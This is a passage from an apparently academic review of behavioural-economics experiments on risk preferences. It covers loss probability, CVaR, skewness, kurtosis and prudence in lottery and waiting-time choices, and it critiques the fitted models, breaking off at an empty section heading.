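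Judgments of risk also depend on the target. One of Lopes's lotteries guarantees at least $70, can pay up to $200, and has the same variance as the short shot. People split about evenly on which of the two was riskier. But when Lopes asked which would be riskier to buy for $100, nearly everyone named the lottery with the guarantee, since it was quite likely to pay well below $100. The moments were the same under both questions, so they can't explain the change.

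Zeisberger (2022), in *Do people care about loss probabilities?*, cites Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), who also link investors' sense of risk to the chance of a loss. His experiments tested whether this link extends to choices. He built two lotteries, LOW with a 25% chance of a loss and HIGH with a 75% chance. Each has four equally likely payoffs. HIGH has a higher mean, a slightly lower variance (1,171 against 1,178) and a higher skewness, so a moment model with the usual signs predicts that people will prefer it. He also tested two versions in which both lotteries had the same chance of a loss.

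| Version | LOW | HIGH | HIGH's lead in the mean | Share choosing LOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different chances of a loss | −45, 0.5, 1, 52 | −40, −1, −0.5, 56 | 1.50 | 69% |
| Both 75% | −45, −1, −0.5, 52 | −40, −6, −2, 56 | 0.63 | 42% |
| Both 25% | −45, 2, 6, 52 | −40, 0.5, 1, 56 | 0.63 | 51% |

The two lower rows make this experiment persuasive. In both, LOW's mean is below the other gamble's by less than in the top row, but LOW no longer has the smaller chance of a loss, and fewer of the 141 participants chose it. Strong curvature in the value function could explain why most people chose LOW in the top row, but it would predict the same majority in the row below, where only 42% chose LOW.

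Zeisberger recommends a model from Diecidue and van de Ven that adds two terms to an ordinary valuation:

$$V(X) = \sum_i p_i\,v(x_i) + \mu^+ P(X>0) - \mu^- P(X<0).$$

The parameters $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ measure how much a person cares about winning and losing, regardless of the amount; they are not means. If $v(x) = x$, HIGH's expected value in the top row is €1.50 higher than LOW's, but LOW gains $0.5\,(\mu^+ + \mu^-)$ from its better chances. The person therefore picks LOW if $\mu^+ + \mu^- > 3$, which means that turning a tiny loss into a tiny gain is worth more than €3 to them. The value function jumps at zero, whereas prospect theory's has only a kink there.

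The stakes were modest, as participants started with €50 and one in twenty played a choice for real money. According to Zeisberger, Levy and Levy found the same pattern in 2009 with real stakes of up to $1,500, and also among fund managers and financial analysts. He reports one clear contrary result, from 2015, when Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven asked people for the sure sum they considered as good as each lottery and found no special aversion to the chance of a loss, even in complex lotteries. The difference in task may explain the disagreement, because if amounts weigh more heavily when people name a price, as they seem to in preference reversals, the chance of a loss would matter less there than in a direct choice.

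The effect persisted with repetition. Another 47 people chose between similar lotteries 50 times, with feedback after every round, and they picked LOW 74% of the time in the first ten rounds and 73% in the last ten. When 54 others had to learn the payoffs from experience, LOW's share rose from 53% to 62%, though 62% is only borderline evidence of a preference.

Zeisberger also asked people how much of their money they would invest in a single lottery over 25 rounds. By the last ten rounds, those who saw LOW were investing 68% and those who saw HIGH 39%. For someone who invests everything in every round, the final outcome of HIGH stochastically dominates that of LOW, because HIGH's higher mean accumulates. Part of the gap seems to come from people misjudging this. A week later, participants estimated what full investment would have produced from the original 20 Swiss francs. The median guesses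 were 24.5 francs for LOW and 23.0 for HIGH, while the correct expected amounts were 22.0 and 29.9.

### Percentiles and the average of the worst outcomes

Other measures concern the bad end of a distribution and don't need a line between gains and losses. The 20th percentile of a lottery is the lowest outcome $x$ for which the chance of getting $x$ or less is at least 20%. It marks where the worst fifth ends but doesn't measure how bad the outcomes inside it are. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome within that fifth. If an outcome straddles the boundary, only the part of its probability that falls inside counts. Both measures can use any other level in place of 20%.

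In gamble G, the chance of getting 0 is only 6.25%, but the chance of getting 40 or less is 68.75%, so the 20th percentile is 40. The worst fifth consists of the whole 0.0625 on the zero and another 0.1375 from the 40:

$$\text{CVaR}_{20\%} = \frac{0.0625 \times 0 + 0.1375 \times 40}{0.20} = 27.5 .$$

Gamble H pays 20 with probability 0.3125, so the worst fifth of its outcomes all pay 20, and its 20th percentile and CVaR are both 20. G and H have the same four moments but differ clearly on the features in this section.

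| | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | 0 | 20 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0 | 20 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 27.5 | 20 |
| 20th percentile | 40 | 20 |
| Chance of at least 50 | 31% | 69% |

A person who judges gambles by the average of their worst fifth of outcomes prefers G, while a person who fears the single worst outcome or needs 50 prefers H. The two gambles have the same CVaR at a level of 12.5%, so which one looks safer depends on the level. For waiting times, the longest delays are the worst outcomes, so tail-based models average those.

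The height of Lopes's Lorenz curve at 20% is 0.2 times the CVaR divided by the mean, or 11% for G. When lotteries have equal means, her security-minded people are therefore people who care about CVaR. But the worst cases and the chance of a loss can favour different lotteries, as they do in Zeisberger's main choice. The worst quarter of outcomes is −45 for LOW and −40 for HIGH, so CVaR at 25% favours HIGH, but only 31% of people chose it.

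### What a single feature leaves out

The main objection to these rules is that each ignores most of the information about a gamble. Suppose one bet has a 60% chance of winning 1 and otherwise loses 1,000, while another has a 59% chance of winning 1,000 and otherwise loses 1. Anyone who strictly maximises the chance of winning takes the first bet.

The rules also handle dominance badly. A bet that wins 100 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 5 dominates one that wins 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 50. Both have the same chance of winning, so the chance-of-winning rule with logit noise predicts that half of people choose the second bet, which is worse in every outcome. CVaR can also miss dominance, because it ignores outcomes outside the worst tail. For example, raising L's top prize from 180 to 300 leaves its CVaR for the worst fifth at 80.

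These are ties where there should be a preference, but the Lorenz curve can also reverse a preference, because it measures shares of the prize money, not the amount. A sure 5 lies on the diagonal, which represents perfect security, while a coin flip between 10 and 20 lies below it. Someone who judged security by the curve alone would choose the sure 5. Lopes avoided this problem by giving all her lotteries about the same mean.

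Combining a feature with the mean solves many of these problems. If a person values a lottery at its mean plus some positive multiple of its CVaR, improving any outcome raises the mean and can't lower the CVaR, so they never prefer a dominated lottery. They would accept the free ticket, which has a CVaR of 0 and a mean of 20. Diecidue and van de Ven's model also satisfies dominance, as long as $v$ increases with money, because an upward jump at zero only makes gains more attractive relative to losses.

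A dislike of losing as such can't fully explain people's preferences either, because adding a small loss to a simple gamble can make people rate it as more attractive. The gamble with the added loss is dominated, meaning its outcomes are never better and sometimes worse, so neither the chance of a loss nor a jump in utility at zero can explain its appeal. One possible reason is that a prize looks better next to a small loss than next to nothing.

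## When the lower-variance option loses

People sometimes choose the higher-variance of two options with the same mean, which someone who dislikes variance should not do. In their 1979 article on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky asked 72 people to choose between a sure 5 and a 0.001 chance of winning 5,000. Both options have a mean of 5. The gamble has a variance of 24,975 and the sure sum has none, yet 72% chose the gamble. When the same amounts were losses, 83% chose to lose 5 for certain.

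### Which weights fit both choices

The gamble over losses is the mirror image of the gamble over gains. Both have the same variance and a kurtosis of 998, but the skewness is +31.6 for the gains and −31.6 for the losses. The gamble and the sure sum differ in mean and variance by the same amounts in both questions, so a model with only mean and variance predicts the same share of gamblers in both. No weight on variance can produce 72% in one and 17% in the other, and adding kurtosis doesn't help.

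A weight on skewness does, if we count the skewness of a sure sum as zero. Under the logit rule, the logarithm of the odds of gambling equals $\theta$ times the difference in value. The log-odds are 0.94 for the gains and −1.59 for the losses. Variance pushes both in the same direction and skewness pushes them in opposite directions, so variance accounts for their average, −0.32, and skewness for half the difference, 1.27. Dividing by 24,975 and 31.6 gives

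$$\theta a \approx -0.000013, \qquad \theta b \approx 0.040 .$$

People with these weights dislike variance a little and like skewness, and one unit of skewness makes up for about 3,100 units of variance.

Two weights can always match two choice shares, so the fit is weak evidence for the model unless the weights also predict other choices. Suppose $a$ is −0.01, as in the free-ticket example. Then $b$ must be about 31, and gamble L, which pays 80 nine times in ten, is worth a sure 164. M is worth −2, although it can't lose money. Setting $a$ to −0.0001 avoids these absurd values, but L and M are then worth 90.7 and 89.1, which are almost equal. With either value of $a$, the fitted $\theta b$ of 0.040 implies that 55% of people would choose L over M. But when Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster's participants chose between L and M scaled up by 1.2, more than 90% chose the right-skewed gamble. $\theta$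 may differ in their experiment, because different people answering different questions may respond more or less sharply, but it would have to be about ten times larger to close that gap.

Cumulative prospect theory accounts for the choices in both of Kahneman and Tversky's questions with one assumption, that people give rare outcomes too much weight. With the 1992 parameters, a 0.001 chance of winning 5,000 gets a weight of 0.014 and is worth about as much as a sure gain of 40. The same overweighting makes a 0.001 chance of losing 5,000 worse than a sure loss of 5.

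### Spread relative to the mean

The idea that variance might be the wrong thing to measure is old. Alderfer and Bierman's *Choices with Risk* (1970) was already subtitled "Beyond the Mean and Variance". One alternative is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It captures why a standard deviation of $100 seems large for a gamble with a mean of $200 and trivial for one with a mean of $5 million.

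The best evidence for the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) comes from animals. *Predicting Risk Sensitivity in Humans and Lower Animals* (Weber, Shafir and Blais, 2004) reviewed experiments in which bees, wasps, fish and birds chose between a constant food reward and a variable one with the same mean. In the experiments on bees and wasps foraging for nectar, the coefficient of variation explained 71% of the differences in how strongly the insects avoided or sought risk, while the variance explained 1%.

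For people, the coefficient of variation had only a small advantage over variance. Weber and colleagues collected 226 choices from 20 studies, each between a sure outcome and a two-outcome gamble with the same mean. For gains of money, a regression that used the coefficient of variation and other predictors, such as whether the stakes were real, explained 62% of the differences in how many people chose the sure outcome. The same regression with variance instead explained 52%. For losses of money, the figures were 59% and 56%, and neither measure had a clear effect.

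They suspected that the difference arose because animals learn about their options by trying them. So they ran the same five choices in two experiments. In one, 110 students drew cards from two decks until they felt ready to choose. In the other, 55 students saw the outcomes and probabilities in pie charts. Both groups played for money.

| Sure sum | Gamble | Variance | Coefficient of variation | Chose sure sum after sampling | Chose sure sum from description |
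|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10% chance of $10 | 9 | 3.00 | 68% | 40% |
| $3 | 50% chance of $6 | 9 | 1.00 | 39% | 25% |
| $9 | 90% chance of $10 | 9 | 0.33 | 24% | 72% |
| $1 | 50% chance of $2 | 1 | 1.00 | 58% | 24% |
| $6 | 50% chance of $12 | 36 | 1.00 | 42% | 45% |

People who learned about the gambles by sampling chose the safer option more often when the coefficient was higher (a correlation of 0.84 across the five pairs), while variance did not predict their choices. The coefficient failed to predict the choices of people who read descriptions of the gambles (a correlation of −0.29).

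The sure sum has no variance, but fewer than half of the students chose it in four of the five choices (last column). With 55 people, shares of 40% and 45% could easily come from an evenly split population, but 25% and 24% could not. Fixed weights on variance and skewness don't fit the first three rows either. Those three gambles have the same variance and skewnesses of +2.67, 0 and −2.67, so the share choosing the sure sum over the middle gamble should be halfway between the other two shares in log-odds, at about 57%. The observed share was 25%. A weight on kurtosis could account for the difference, because kurtosis is 8.1 for the outer two gambles and 1 for the middle one.

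Cox and Sadiraj (2009), in *On the Coefficient of Variation as a Criterion for Decision under Risk*, showed that choosing by the coefficient of variation can also violate dominance. The coefficient is 1/3 for a coin flip between 2 and 4, and 1/2 for a flip between 2 and 6. Someone who dislikes a high coefficient strongly enough will choose the first flip, although the second has the same low prize and a larger high prize.

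They tested this with 66 students. The first choice was between a sure $10.50 and a 60% chance of $22. The second was between two gambles that paid $10 with probability 0.95 and differed only in the remaining outcome, $20 or $74. In both choices the options have means of $10.50 and $13.20, but the gap in the coefficient is slightly larger in the second. Anyone who takes the sure $10.50 because of the coefficient should also prefer the gamble with the $20 prize. Thirty-seven students took the $10.50 and one was indifferent, but all 66 chose the gamble with the $74 prize. In a further experiment, 50 students made six choices between a sure sum and a gamble with the same mean. The gambles' coefficients ranged from 0.21 to 2.50 and had no detectable relation to how often the students chose the sure sum.

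### When more is worse

Some theories predict that people and animals avoid variance in things they want and seek it in things they don't. Weber and colleagues describe one, scalar utility theory, which assumes that animals remember large amounts less precisely than small ones. It predicts risk seeking whenever larger amounts are worse, as with delays. If the theory is right, a dislike of variance is not a general trait, and waiting times are a good place to look for exceptions.

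Kagan and colleagues ran a series of experiments in which American online workers had to sit through real waits. In Study 1, 316 people each filled in six lists of choices. One option always paid $1 after a 1-minute wait. The other paid an amount that changed from row to row, after a longer wait that was usually uncertain. The row at which someone switched options showed how much they wanted to be paid for the longer wait. At the end, the computer drew one of their choices, and they waited as long as the option they had picked required.

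Each person saw only one type of uncertain wait: two equally likely durations, a uniform distribution (every duration within a range is equally likely) or an exponential distribution (mostly short waits and a few long ones). All three types had the same means and standard deviations. Raising the mean from 5 to 10 minutes added 49 cents to the price. With the three types combined, raising the standard deviation from 0 to 1 minute added 12 cents, from 1 to 2 minutes added 5 cents, and from 1 to 5 minutes added 19 cents. In a pilot study of 206 people using two-outcome waits, a large spread also raised the price.

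Exponential waits were an exception. With a mean of 5 minutes, people asked for $2.17 when the standard deviation was 1 and $2.15 when it was 2. With a mean of 10, they asked for $2.67 and $2.63 as the standard deviation rose from 1 to 5. Prices also differed between types of distribution with the same mean and variance, although this difference was only just significant (p = 0.045).

Each type is a location-scale family, so within a type the wait with more variance is also a mean-preserving spread of the other. Overall, people disliked such spreads, but the same study's results for sure waits give a reason to expect the opposite. A sure 5-minute wait cost $1.79 on average and a sure 10-minute wait $2.26. Since the alternative was $1 for 1 minute, the first four extra minutes cost 79 cents and the next five only 47. If each additional minute hurts less than the one before, a person should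 like spread in waiting times, just as someone who values each additional euro less than the one before should dislike spread in money.

### Two waits that differ only in variance

In Study 2A, which did not use price lists, 156 people chose directly between two waits that each paid $6. Every wait had a mean of 9 minutes and could last any odd number of minutes from 1 to 17. Because the means are equal, the coefficient of variation ranks these waits exactly as the standard deviation does. In three of the choices, both waits had zero skewness and almost the same kurtosis, so they differed almost only in variance. People chose the lower-variance wait 41.0%, 41.0% and 41.7% of the time.

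The published p-values for these shares, 0.988, 0.988 and 0.981, come from one-sided tests. Kagan and colleagues had predicted that people would choose the lower variance, so each p-value is the probability that a group choosing at random would pick it at least as often as the participants did. The values are high because the participants picked it less often than chance would predict. If people chose at random, the probability of a share of 41.0% or lower would be about 0.012. A two-sided test, which allows for a preference in either direction, doubles that to about 0.025. This is decent evidence for a mild preference for the higher variance.

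The preference was also mild in that most people switched. The published shares imply that 43 of the 156 people took the higher variance all three times, 23 took the lower variance all three times, and 90 switched. If everyone had chosen independently each time, with the same 59% chance of taking the higher variance, only about 32 people would have always taken the higher variance and about 11 the lower. A minority therefore had steady tastes, some for higher variance and some for lower.

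The first of the three pairs is the most informative. Call the waits narrow and wide.

| Minutes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow wait | 3.5% | 8% | 21% | 13% | 9% | 13% | 21% | 8% | 3.5% |
| Wide wait | 12% | 8% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 8% | 12% |

The standard deviation is 4.24 for the narrow wait and 5.09 for the wide one, and the kurtosis of both is 1.87. Three changes turn the narrow wait into the wide one:

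- Move 3 points of probability from 5 minutes, half to 1 minute and half to 9, and 3 points from 13 minutes, half to 9 and half to 17.
- Move 6 points from 5 minutes to 1, and 6 points from 13 minutes to 17.
- Move 1 point from 7 minutes to 1, and 1 point from 11 minutes to 17.

Each change moves probability outwards and leaves the mean at 9 minutes, so the wide wait is a mean-preserving spread of the narrow one. By Rothschild and Stiglitz's theorem, anyone who minds each extra minute more than the one before should prefer the narrow wait, and anyone who minds each extra minute less than the one before should prefer the wide wait, as 59% of participants did. For example, if the disutility of a wait is the square root of its length, the narrow wait is as bad as a certain wait of 8.4 minutes and the wide one is as bad as a certain wait of 8.1 minutes.

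Kagan and colleagues mainly explain their results by proposing that people avoid a "thick" right tail, in which a lot of probability piles up at or near the longest wait. This doesn't explain the first pair. The wide wait has a 12% chance of lasting 17 minutes and only an 8% chance of lasting 15, so it has a small spike at the maximum. The narrow wait has a 3.5% chance of lasting 17 minutes and no spike, so a person who wanted to avoid a spike at the maximum would have picked it. In the other two pairs, the higher-variance wait is again a mean-preserving spread with a greater chance of 17 minutes (18% against 2%, and 24% against 5.5%). But the lower-variance wait in those pairs has a hump at 15 minutes, of 26% and 39%, so a dislike of humps near the maximum could explain those choices.

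Diminishing sensitivity predicts that people would like spread in Study 1 too, but there they charged more for it. Perhaps people dislike uncertainty itself when they compare an uncertain wait with a sure minute, and this dislike matters less when both waits are uncertain. The two studies also used different tasks, pricing and choosing, and people can weigh the same features differently in each.

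### Waits that differ only in skewness or kurtosis

In three more pairs in Study 2A, participants chose between a wait with a symmetric distribution and a positively skewed one with nearly the same variance and kurtosis. Positive skewness here means a longer tail of long waits. The symmetric wait got 34% of the choices in one pair, 64% in another and 67% in the third.

The linear moment model can't produce this result. In the first two of these pairs, the skewness differs by the same amount, 0.30, and the other moments hardly differ. A fixed weight on skewness therefore implies the same share in both, but the shares were on opposite sides of 50%. A more flexible function could still fit, because the standard deviation was 5 in the first pair and 6 in the second, and people might like skewness at low variance and dislike it at high variance.

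The distributions suggest a simpler explanation. The skewed wait people liked had a 58.5% chance of lasting 7 minutes or less, compared with 46% for the symmetric alternative, and only a 6.5% chance of lasting 17 minutes. The two they disliked had a 29% and a 35% chance of lasting 17 minutes.

The last three pairs varied the kurtosis. Kagan and colleagues had predicted that people would prefer the option with lower kurtosis, but fewer than half did in each pair (49%, 36% and 34%). In the second and third of these pairs, the option with higher kurtosis had a lower chance of a long wait of 15 minutes or more, 20% against 28% in one pair and 32% against 44.5% in the other.

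### A long tail against a spike

In Study 2B, with 165 people, neither of the two features of the distribution tested had a consistent effect on choices. All waits again had a mean of about 9 minutes, and the two waits in each pair had nearly the same variance. In three pairs, one wait had three possible durations and the other had nine. The wait with three got 42%, 33% and 58% of the choices. Another three pairs compared a wait with its mirror image. In two of these, the most likely duration was 7 minutes in one version and 11 in the other, and the 7-minute version got 52% and 61%. In the third, the most likely durations were 1 and 17 minutes, and the choices split almost evenly.

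The remaining three pairs did. In each, one wait had a large spike in probability at 15 or 17 minutes, its longest or nearly longest duration. The other could last up to 25 minutes, but its longest durations were all unlikely. In the first pair, the spiked wait had a 29% chance of lasting exactly 17 minutes, while the long-tailed wait had a 14.5% chance of lasting 17 or more, including a 1% chance of 25. Participants chose the long-tailed wait 84%, 82% and 76% of the time in the three pairs, and 59% of them chose it all three times. This is by far the largest effect in Studies 2A and 2B.

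Study 2C suggests that people like long tails more strongly than they dislike spikes. Its 158 participants chose between two waits with the same mean and range, one with visible probabilities and one with unknown probabilities. Between 81% and 94% preferred a visible long tail to the unknown wait, while between 57% and 65% preferred the unknown wait to a visible spike.

The abstract states that people prefer long tails "even when controlling for mean, variance, and higher moments", but the tail pairs in Study 2B control only for mean and variance. In the first pair, the spiked wait has a skewness of 0.30 and a kurtosis of 1.45, while the long-tailed wait has a skewness of 0.58 and a kurtosis of 2.57. The kurtosis gap is 2.2 in the second pair and 0.9 in the third. Someone who likes skewness and kurtosis in waits would choose the long tail every time, so these choices don't show that moments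 are insufficient to predict choice.

Two of the pairs that compared three durations with nine test that claim better, because the two waits in each pair nearly match on all four moments. In the first pair, the standard deviations are 7.04 and 6.99, the skewness 0.08 and 0.11, and the kurtosis 1.27 and 1.14. In the second, the standard deviations are 6.01 and 6.00, the skewness 0.26 and 0.30, and the kurtosis 1.69 and 1.45. In the first pair 58% of people chose the simpler wait, and in the second 42% did, so choices were nearly even when the moments nearly matched. With 165 people, these differences from 50% are borderline statistically significant.

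The waits in the tail pairs also differ in simpler ways than the shape of the tail. The long-tailed wait was less likely to last 15 minutes or more in all three pairs (20.5% against 33%, 16% against 30.5%, and 27% against 44%), so anyone who wanted to be done in under 15 minutes would choose it. It was also more likely to last only 1 minute (13% against 9%, 5% against 1%, and 23% against 20%). The more popular wait also had the better chance of lasting only 1 minute in eight of the nine pairs of Study 2A that varied a single moment, including the narrow and wide waits. This isn't a general rule, since it fails in most of the other pairs in Study 2B, but it suggests that people look at the good end of the distribution as well as the bad one.

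Study 3 supports the same conclusion. Of its 319 participants, 78% wanted to know the chance of a long wait more than the chance of a medium one, and 68% more than the chance of a short one. But when they priced the waits, the chance of a short wait affected their prices about as much as the chance of a long one.

### What the fitted models predict

Kagan and colleagues fitted seven models to the choices from Studies 2A and 2B and a follow-up study that used price lists. Four used moments, starting with the mean alone and adding variance, skewness and kurtosis one at a time. The other three used the mean, a percentile of the wait (the 70th, 80th or 90th), and the average wait beyond that percentile (CVaR).

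In the choice between the narrow and wide waits, 41% chose the narrow one. The mean alone predicts that 50% would, the models with variance, or with variance and skewness, predict 52%, and the four-moment model predicts 49%. The tail models predict 47% with the 70th percentile, 36% with the 80th and 47% with the 90th. Only the 80th-percentile model predicts a clear majority for the wide wait, and its figure rises to 41% if one averages all waits at or above the 80th percentile instead of exactly the longest fifth.

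The next table shows the same calculation for the nine single-moment pairs in Study 2A and the three tail pairs in Study 2B. It leaves out each model's small constant, which can't favour either wait because the experimenters randomised the waits' positions on the screen.

| Share choosing | Pair | Observed | Four moments | Tail model, 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower variance | Standard deviation 4.2 against 5.1 | 41% | 49% | 36% |
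| | 5.0 against 6.0 | 41% | 48% | 37% |
| | 6.0 against 6.9 | 42% | 48% | 49% |
| Symmetric wait | Skewness 0 against 0.30, standard deviation 5 | 34% | 47% | 46% |
| | Skewness 0 against 0.30, standard deviation 6 | 64% | 47% | 59% |
| | Skewness 0 against 0.11, standard deviation 7 | 67% | 48% | 50% |
| Lower kurtosis | 1.87 against 2.37 | 49% | 43% | 46% |
| | 1.43 against 1.87 | 36% | 44% | 32% |
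| | 1.12 against 1.43 | 34% | 46% | 40% |
| Long tail | First tail pair | 84% | 67% | 71% |
| | Second tail pair | 82% | 81% | 71% |
| | Third tail pair | 76% | 66% | 80% |

The tail model misses the observed share by 7.5 percentage points on average, and the four-moment model misses it by 10. Both predict that most people choose the long tail. The four-moment model predicts this because its fitted weights on skewness (0.39) and kurtosis (0.55) are positive. It fails most clearly on the second and third skewness pairs, where it predicts that a narrow majority will choose the wait that about two-thirds of people rejected.

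An expected-utility model whose cost is the square root of the wait has no parameters to fit, yet it picks the more popular wait in eight of the nine pairs from Study 2A, missing only the first skewness pair. It fails on the tail pairs, though. It makes the long-tailed and spiked waits in the first pair almost equally bad, at 7.8 and 7.9 minutes, and it favours the spike in the third. Kagan and colleagues report trying power utility functions, which include the square root, and exponential ones, but they published estimates only for the moment and tail models. Diminishing sensitivity may therefore explain much of Study 2A, but it does not fully explain the strong preference for long tails.

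### How much the better fit is worth

By the Akaike criterion, where lower is better, the four-moment model scores 6,163. Tail models score better when the tail begins at the 80th percentile (6,112) or the 90th (6,132), but worse when it begins at the 70th (6,241), although they all have one parameter fewer than the four-moment model. So whether tail models beat the four-moment model depends on where the tail begins, and the theory doesn't determine that point.

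Kagan and colleagues say they settled on this specification "after extensive exploration", having tried models with only a percentile, models with only CVaR, and various combinations. The Akaike criterion penalises a model for its own parameters but not for the alternatives they tried and dropped, so a gap of 51 points overstates how much better the chosen model would do on new choices. They also fitted and scored all the models on the same data. Only 4,173 of the 27,168 observations are direct choices between two waits. The rest are rows of price lists, which they weighted to allow for the larger number of decisions.

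The sign of the CVaR weight raises a more serious doubt. In finance, a higher average in the worst part of the loss distribution makes an investment less attractive. In the tail model, the weight on it is positive, +0.33. With the other two weights, the value of a wait $T$ is

$$V(T) = -0.540\,\mu + 0.331\,\text{CVaR}_{80\%} - 0.214\,P_{80},$$

where $P_{80}$ is the 80th percentile. Suppose a wait in the longest fifth, with probability $p$, becomes $d$ minutes longer. The mean rises by $pd$, which lowers the value by $0.540\,pd$. The average of the longest fifth rises by $pd/0.2 = 5pd$, which raises the value by $1.655\,pd$. On balance the wait becomes more attractive. If the 1% chance of 25 minutes in the first long-tailed wait became a 1% chance of 65 minutes, the model would predict that 61% of people choose the longer version over the original, which is never worse. Kagan and colleagues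 used a dominated wait as an attention check, so they themselves expected sensible participants to avoid such options.

In these experiments, the weight on CVaR can be positive even if nobody likes long delays. Nearly all the direct choices were between waits with the same mean. If the mean stays at 9 minutes and the longest fifth of waits gets longer, the other four-fifths must get shorter on average. A positive weight can therefore reflect a liking for short waits most of the time, which diminishing sensitivity also predicts. The 90th-percentile model has the same defect to a greater degree. The 70th-percentile model narrowly avoids it, but it is the one that fits worse than the four-moment model.

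Kagan and colleagues used the 80th-percentile model to simulate service systems with either one shared queue or a separate queue for each server. In the 27 scenarios where demand didn't exceed capacity, the shared queue was always better under a model in which customers care only about the mean wait. Under the 80th-percentile model, separate queues were better in eight of those scenarios, all with two servers. Kagan and colleagues attribute this to the long tails that separate queues produce, which customers in the simulation "do not mind". Since the 80th-percentile model counts longer delays in that tail as an improvement, the result is little evidence of whether real customers would be better off in separate queues.

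## Whether skewness and kurtosis have steady effects

The linear moment model gives each person one weight on skewness and one on kurtosis. Someone who likes skewness should therefore like it in every lottery, and a group's average preference shouldn't change direction when a researcher changes the stakes, the number of outcomes or the way people learn about them. The waiting-time experiment found an exception. The more skewed option got most of the choices in one pair but not in another, although the gap in skewness was the same. Many experiments with money test the same prediction with matched pairs.

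### Two-outcome lotteries

The best evidence for a steady preference for right skew comes from lotteries with two outcomes. Ebert and Wiesen gave 72 students in Bonn eight Mao pairs. In one pair, the left-skewed option lost 80 with probability 0.25 and otherwise lost nothing, while the right-skewed option won 40 with probability 0.25 and otherwise lost 40. Both have a mean of −20 and a variance of 1,200, but their skewness is −1.15 and +1.15, respectively. Students started this choice with 160 units of experimental money, worth €24. Across the eight pairs, they chose the right-skewed option 77% of the time. Forty-three students chose it in at least seven pairs, and only three chose it in one or none.

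The online poker decisions, which also involve two-outcome risks, show a similar pattern. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues found that players in every subgroup they examined liked skewness, whereas the effect of variance was less robust.

In *Skewness Seeking*, Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto tested whether people take more risk as skewness rises. They recruited 148 Canadian students and 131 executives attending courses at a French business school. Each person saw lists of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, with the riskier one becoming more attractive down the list. Across three versions of the list, the means and variances stayed the same, but the skewness of the riskier lotteries was 0, 1.69 or 2.67.

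In Åstebro and colleagues' experiment, people chose the safer lottery 0.46 fewer times out of ten when the skewness was 1.69 than when it was 0, and 0.72 fewer times when it was 2.67. Both figures are about 0.27 fewer safe choices per unit of skewness, as we would expect if skewness had a fixed weight. Students and executives reacted alike, and the effect persisted when the stakes were 20 times larger. Åstebro and colleagues cite Brünner, Levínský and Qiu (2011) among the earlier experiments in which most people sought skewness.

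These results fit the moment model well, but as with L and M, they can't separate the effect of skewness from the effect of payoff size. Raising the skewness of a two-outcome lottery while holding its mean and variance fixed raises both payoffs. Åstebro and colleagues' riskier lotteries had ten equally likely prizes, but the most skewed ones must have had nine equal prizes and one much larger one, which gives them the same shape as gamble L. They attribute the liking for skewness to uneven probability weights, because they found no sign that people like risk as such.

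### Prudence

In economics, prudence is a stricter concept than skewness seeking. Suppose a coin flip decides whether someone loses a fixed amount $k$, and the person must add a zero-mean risk $\varepsilon$ to one of the two outcomes. Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger (2006) defined a prudent person as one who always adds the risk to the outcome without the loss. In expected utility theory, prudence corresponds to a positive third derivative of the utility function, which also makes people save more when their future income is uncertain.

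Both placements of the extra risk give the same mean and variance. Ebert and Wiesen show how the prudent option differs from the other in skewness and kurtosis:

$$\Delta S = \frac{3k\,E[\varepsilon^2]}{2\sigma^3}, \qquad \Delta K = \frac{2k\,E[\varepsilon^3]}{\sigma^4}.$$

The prudent option always has higher skewness, but its kurtosis may be higher or lower, depending on which way the extra risk is skewed. A prudent person must prefer it in either case. Someone who seeks skewness but strongly dislikes kurtosis will sometimes choose the other option, so skewness seeking doesn't imply prudence. If the extra risk is a fair coin flip, the two options have equal kurtosis, and the experiment tests little more than a liking for skewness.

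An early experiment by Deck and Schlesinger had this limitation. In one question, people chose whether to face a coin flip for $1 when they were $9 richer or when they were not. According to Healthcare Economist's *Testing for Prudence* (2008), 61% answered prudently, but only 14% did so in all six questions.

Ebert and Wiesen used skewed extra risks in 16 pairs and found that 65% of choices were prudent. They classified 34 of the 72 students as prudent, for making at least 12 prudent choices, and 6 as imprudent. Of the 43 students who nearly always took the right-skewed option in the Mao pairs, only 23 were prudent. The correlation between the number of right-skewed choices and the number of prudent choices was 0.28. If a single weight on skewness explained both kinds of choice, they should have matched more closely, although some of the gap may be noise.

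The two pairs with the most extreme kurtosis are the most informative. In both, the coin decides whether the person gains 40 or nothing. The extra risk is either a 10% chance of losing 120 and a 90% chance of winning 13.3, or a 10% chance of winning 120 and a 90% chance of losing 13.3.

| Extra risk | Option | Outcomes | Skewness | Kurtosis | Share choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare loss | Prudent | 53.3 (0.45), 0 (0.50), −80 (0.05) | −0.90 | 3.9 | 50% |
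| | Other | 40 (0.50), 13.3 (0.45), −120 (0.05) | −3.21 | 13.4 | 50% |
| Rare gain | Prudent | 160 (0.05), 26.7 (0.45), 0 (0.50) | +3.21 | 13.4 | 75% |
| | Other | 120 (0.05), 40 (0.50), −13.3 (0.45) | +0.90 | 3.9 | 25% |

The prudent option's skewness is higher by 2.31 in both pairs. Its kurtosis is lower in the rare-loss pair and higher in the rare-gain pair, but people chose it more often in the rare-gain pair. A linear moment model can match these shares only if people like kurtosis. The chances of winning and losing offer a simpler explanation. In the rare-gain pair, the prudent option never loses, while the other option loses 45% of the time. In the rare-loss pair, the prudent option wins 45% of the time, while the other wins 95% of the time.

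Ebert and Wiesen drew the opposite conclusion about kurtosis. They report that people chose prudently 69% of the time when the prudent option had the lower kurtosis, and 62% when it had the higher. But they reversed the sign of the difference in kurtosis for the eight pairs where the fixed amount is a gain, including the two in the table. Their text and their results table also disagree about which percentage belongs to which group. These percentages therefore can't show whether people dislike kurtosis.

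### Two French studies that disagree

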